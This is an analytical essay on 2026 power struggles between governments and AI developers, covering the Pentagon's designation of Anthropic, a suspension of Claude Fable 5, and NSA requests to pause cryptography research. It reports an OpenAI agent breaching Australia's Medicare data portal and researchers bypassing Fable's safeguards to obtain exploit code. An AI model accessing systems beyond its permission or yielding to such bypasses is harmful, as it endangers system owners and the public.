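Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, prohibited two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused to let a private vendor dictate how it used its tools, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

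When talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, he instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using its products. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's challenge in California, pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is essential to national security and the second that it is a danger.

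Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. The designation was a bigger threat because the government also used it to tell military contractors to cut their ties with the company. Anthropic kept its limits anyway, and its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. That growth doesn't prove the designation was harmless, since Lin found in March that Anthropic was suffering irreparable harm and temporarily blocked the measures.

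The Pentagon and Anthropic each had future deals to consider. If only this deal had mattered, they should have reached an agreement, because both lost something without one. But if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, other vendors could have asked for their own. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company. A penalty that wins no concessions from one supplier may still be worthwhile to a government if it makes the next supplier more compliant.

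### Two statutes and two rulings

The government had based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation made under a military procurement law. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked, but found that it had illegally punished Anthropic for public criticism and given the company no chance to respond. The Pentagon had said it feared that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to models inside national security systems, but Lin found that Anthropic had no such access.

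On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other version of the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that good intentions made no difference because the statute concerns what a company does, not why.

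That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on limits the Pentagon dislikes risks being shut out of contractors' defence work as well as losing its own contract. This strengthens the Pentagon's position against every supplier, however capable its models are.

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not cover the rest of the federal government. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case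 Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though so few cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

### Whether Mythos Preview changed the Pentagon's position

The Pentagon's formal position did not change after Claude Mythos Preview showed strong cyber capabilities in April. Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition against the designation in early June (Fortune, 2026), and government lawyers were still defending the designation in November. If greater capability gave a supplier leverage, the Pentagon should have softened its position.

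Other parts of the government were more interested in working with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, describes ten weeks of close work with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on an executive order about AI security. The work began in late April, soon after the Mythos announcement. Lin also noted that the government kept discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive applications while calling Anthropic a security risk. The timing suggests that Mythos contributed to the government's interest in working with Anthropic, although the company had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years.

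The new model, Mythos, may have had little effect on the Pentagon dispute because its main strength was unrelated to the two disputed limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials could seek it for cyber defence without conceding anything on either. Backing down would also have undermined the Pentagon's claim in court that Anthropic was a risk.

### The order that took Fable offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cyber work. The American government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

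Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

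The evidence of danger was weak. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Officials had more reason to worry about what a better bypass might allow. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable was the same model with more safeguards. That capability helps explain why the government reacted so strongly to a minor finding, but not why one part of the government halted a model that another part had helped test. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later confirmed that there had been no interagency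 review and said that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the government had some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

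Using an AI model is also unlikely to count as an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its trained parameters, and the government has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. But the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer if they work hard at it, so the mere possibility of copying may not be enough.

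An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon took six months to reach its first final judgment. A government can therefore get what it wants from a legally doubtful order before a court has time to overturn it.

### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. His letter listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity.

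Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it rejects harmless requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

Some of these promises only extended work that Anthropic was already doing. A more important term let Lutnick reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

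Fast growth makes this kind of threat more powerful. Anthropic's models sell best for about six months, so an 18-day suspension takes up about a tenth of that period. If the period shrank to three months, the same suspension would take up a fifth. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long dispute especially risky.

### A voluntary limit on GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and never had to withdraw the model. It released the model to a small group on 26 June and to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved, according to Quartz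 (2026).

The government's concern was again cyber capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs but could not build a complete attack on its own.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a framework under which companies could offer the government up to 30 days of early access (Fortune, 2026), and had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. But the government had just forced one of OpenAI's rivals to withdraw its best models, which must have made refusal look dangerous. OpenAI complied but said such restrictions should not become the long-term default.

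The White House may have treated OpenAI more gently for political reasons. Timing may also have mattered, since officials approached OpenAI before its launch, while Anthropic's models were already on sale when the government learned of the bypass. Both companies faced restrictions within two weeks, which suggests that officials were genuinely concerned about cyber capabilities, even if politics influenced whether they issued an order or a request.

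### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried instead about capabilities in models the companies had not released, so delaying a launch would not help.

Public signs of this progress had appeared by July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. Private talks with the government had also begun by summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They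 had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

News of the request broke in early December, after the pauses had started. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Google had largely stopped its cryptography research in November and that Anthropic had held back since October, according to one source. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei was less certain that all of them had. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the NSA also wanted any remaining research confined to small teams that coordinated closely with it.

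On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies promised safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

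The statement and the reports don't necessarily conflict, because a company can pause work without announcing it. Avoiding the subject could let the companies cooperate while publicly arguing against a longer halt.

A pause can give defenders more time, but probably not much. If open-weight developers took six or seven months to repeat a discovery made in October, which is about their lag in cyber capabilities, they would succeed in April or May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so even these two companies might finish only just in time. The lag could be longer, because the discoveries came from unreleased models and cryptography may need different skills from other cyber work. But a pause also hinders defense, because the same research can expose faults in replacement methods before anyone relies on them, as the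 HAWK result shows.

The NSA now seems to want more than voluntary cooperation. Reuters reports that the agency is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on commercial models' ability to find weaknesses. It is unclear whether these will become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicts that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not.

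Both sides have leverage in this dispute. The government can threaten costly rules, but it relies on the companies to learn what their unreleased models have found. Outsiders know even less. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to make security decisions based on "whisper networks".

### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher rules.

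Australia was in a much weaker position than the United States. The US government acted against Fable within three days of its launch, while Australia took about three months to learn that an AI agent had entered one of its systems. The agent was probably out of date by the time Australian officials could respond.

Like any foreign government, Australia also had little power over OpenAI beyond its own market. With a ban, OpenAI would lose only its Australian business, while Australian users would lose one of the leading suppliers. In the same month as the breach, Australian users also lost Fable because of an American order their government had no part in.

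However, capability growth explains little of this weakness. Australia would have been in much the same position if AI were improving slowly, because it lacked information and authority over a foreign company. Faster growth only makes each month of delay more harmful. A legal duty to report such breaches within days would help considerably, even if Australia never had a leading AI company of its own.

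### When companies asked for limits

In September, Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf. But President Trump opposed broad restrictions.

AI companies might need the government's help to slow down even if they all wanted to, so the government could prevent a coordinated slowdown by not acting. Suppose a general slowdown would benefit every company by reducing the risk of a disaster, but a company that slowed down alone would suffer a net loss as customers moved to its rivals. Every company would then support a binding rule, but none would slow down without one. A private agreement might break competition law and would not bind foreign developers.

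Anthropic's support for a slowdown is weak evidence of its motives, because a general slowdown would favour the leading company. A company would show more commitment by supporting limits that hurt it more than they hurt its rivals, such as a cap on its own most advanced training runs.

Trump's opposition to regulation is compatible with his administration's order against Fable, because both leave officials free to decide case by case. A general law would have to set out when the government could block a model, and companies could hold the government to those terms. Anthropic wanted such a law. In its statement on the Fable order, the company supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, and argued that this order had not followed one. Regulation can protect suppliers from an unpredictable government as well as limit what they may do.

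### Which side gained

| Dispute | Government's instrument | Result by early December 2026 | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude | Supply-chain-risk designation | Anthropic kept its limits but lost defence work; courts disagree | Neither |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export order | Offline for 18 days, then back with new commitments | Mostly Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | Informal request | General release delayed by 13 days | OpenAI |
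| Cryptography research | Informal request, with rules under discussion | Reported pauses, but none announced | Probably the companies, for now |
| Medicare breach | Planned new rules | Government informed about three months late | Undecided |
| Call for a slower pace | Refusal to impose broad limits | No binding slowdown | The companies |

The two restricted releases are the clearest evidence of a shift in power towards governments. More capable models gave officials a reason to intervene, and the suppliers had too much to lose from a long delay. The cryptography pauses are also evidence of this shift, but officials knew what to ask for only because the companies had disclosed their progress.

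There is less evidence that power is shifting towards suppliers. Anthropic could reject the Pentagon's terms partly because it earned so much from private customers, and that income came more from rapid sales growth than from a technical lead. The NSA's dependence on what companies choose to report is a stronger example, because the gap between public and private models matters more when capability grows quickly.

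Law and politics explain the Pentagon dispute better than AI capability does. Mythos Preview did not change Hegseth's position, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same company under different statutes. Politics also explains why the September proposal failed, since even the leading suppliers together could not get the president to support a slowdown.

These disputes are a biased sample because they are the ones that became public. VandeHei reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If such interventions are common, the government has more influence over suppliers than is publicly known. But suppliers may also privately persuade officials to drop demands.
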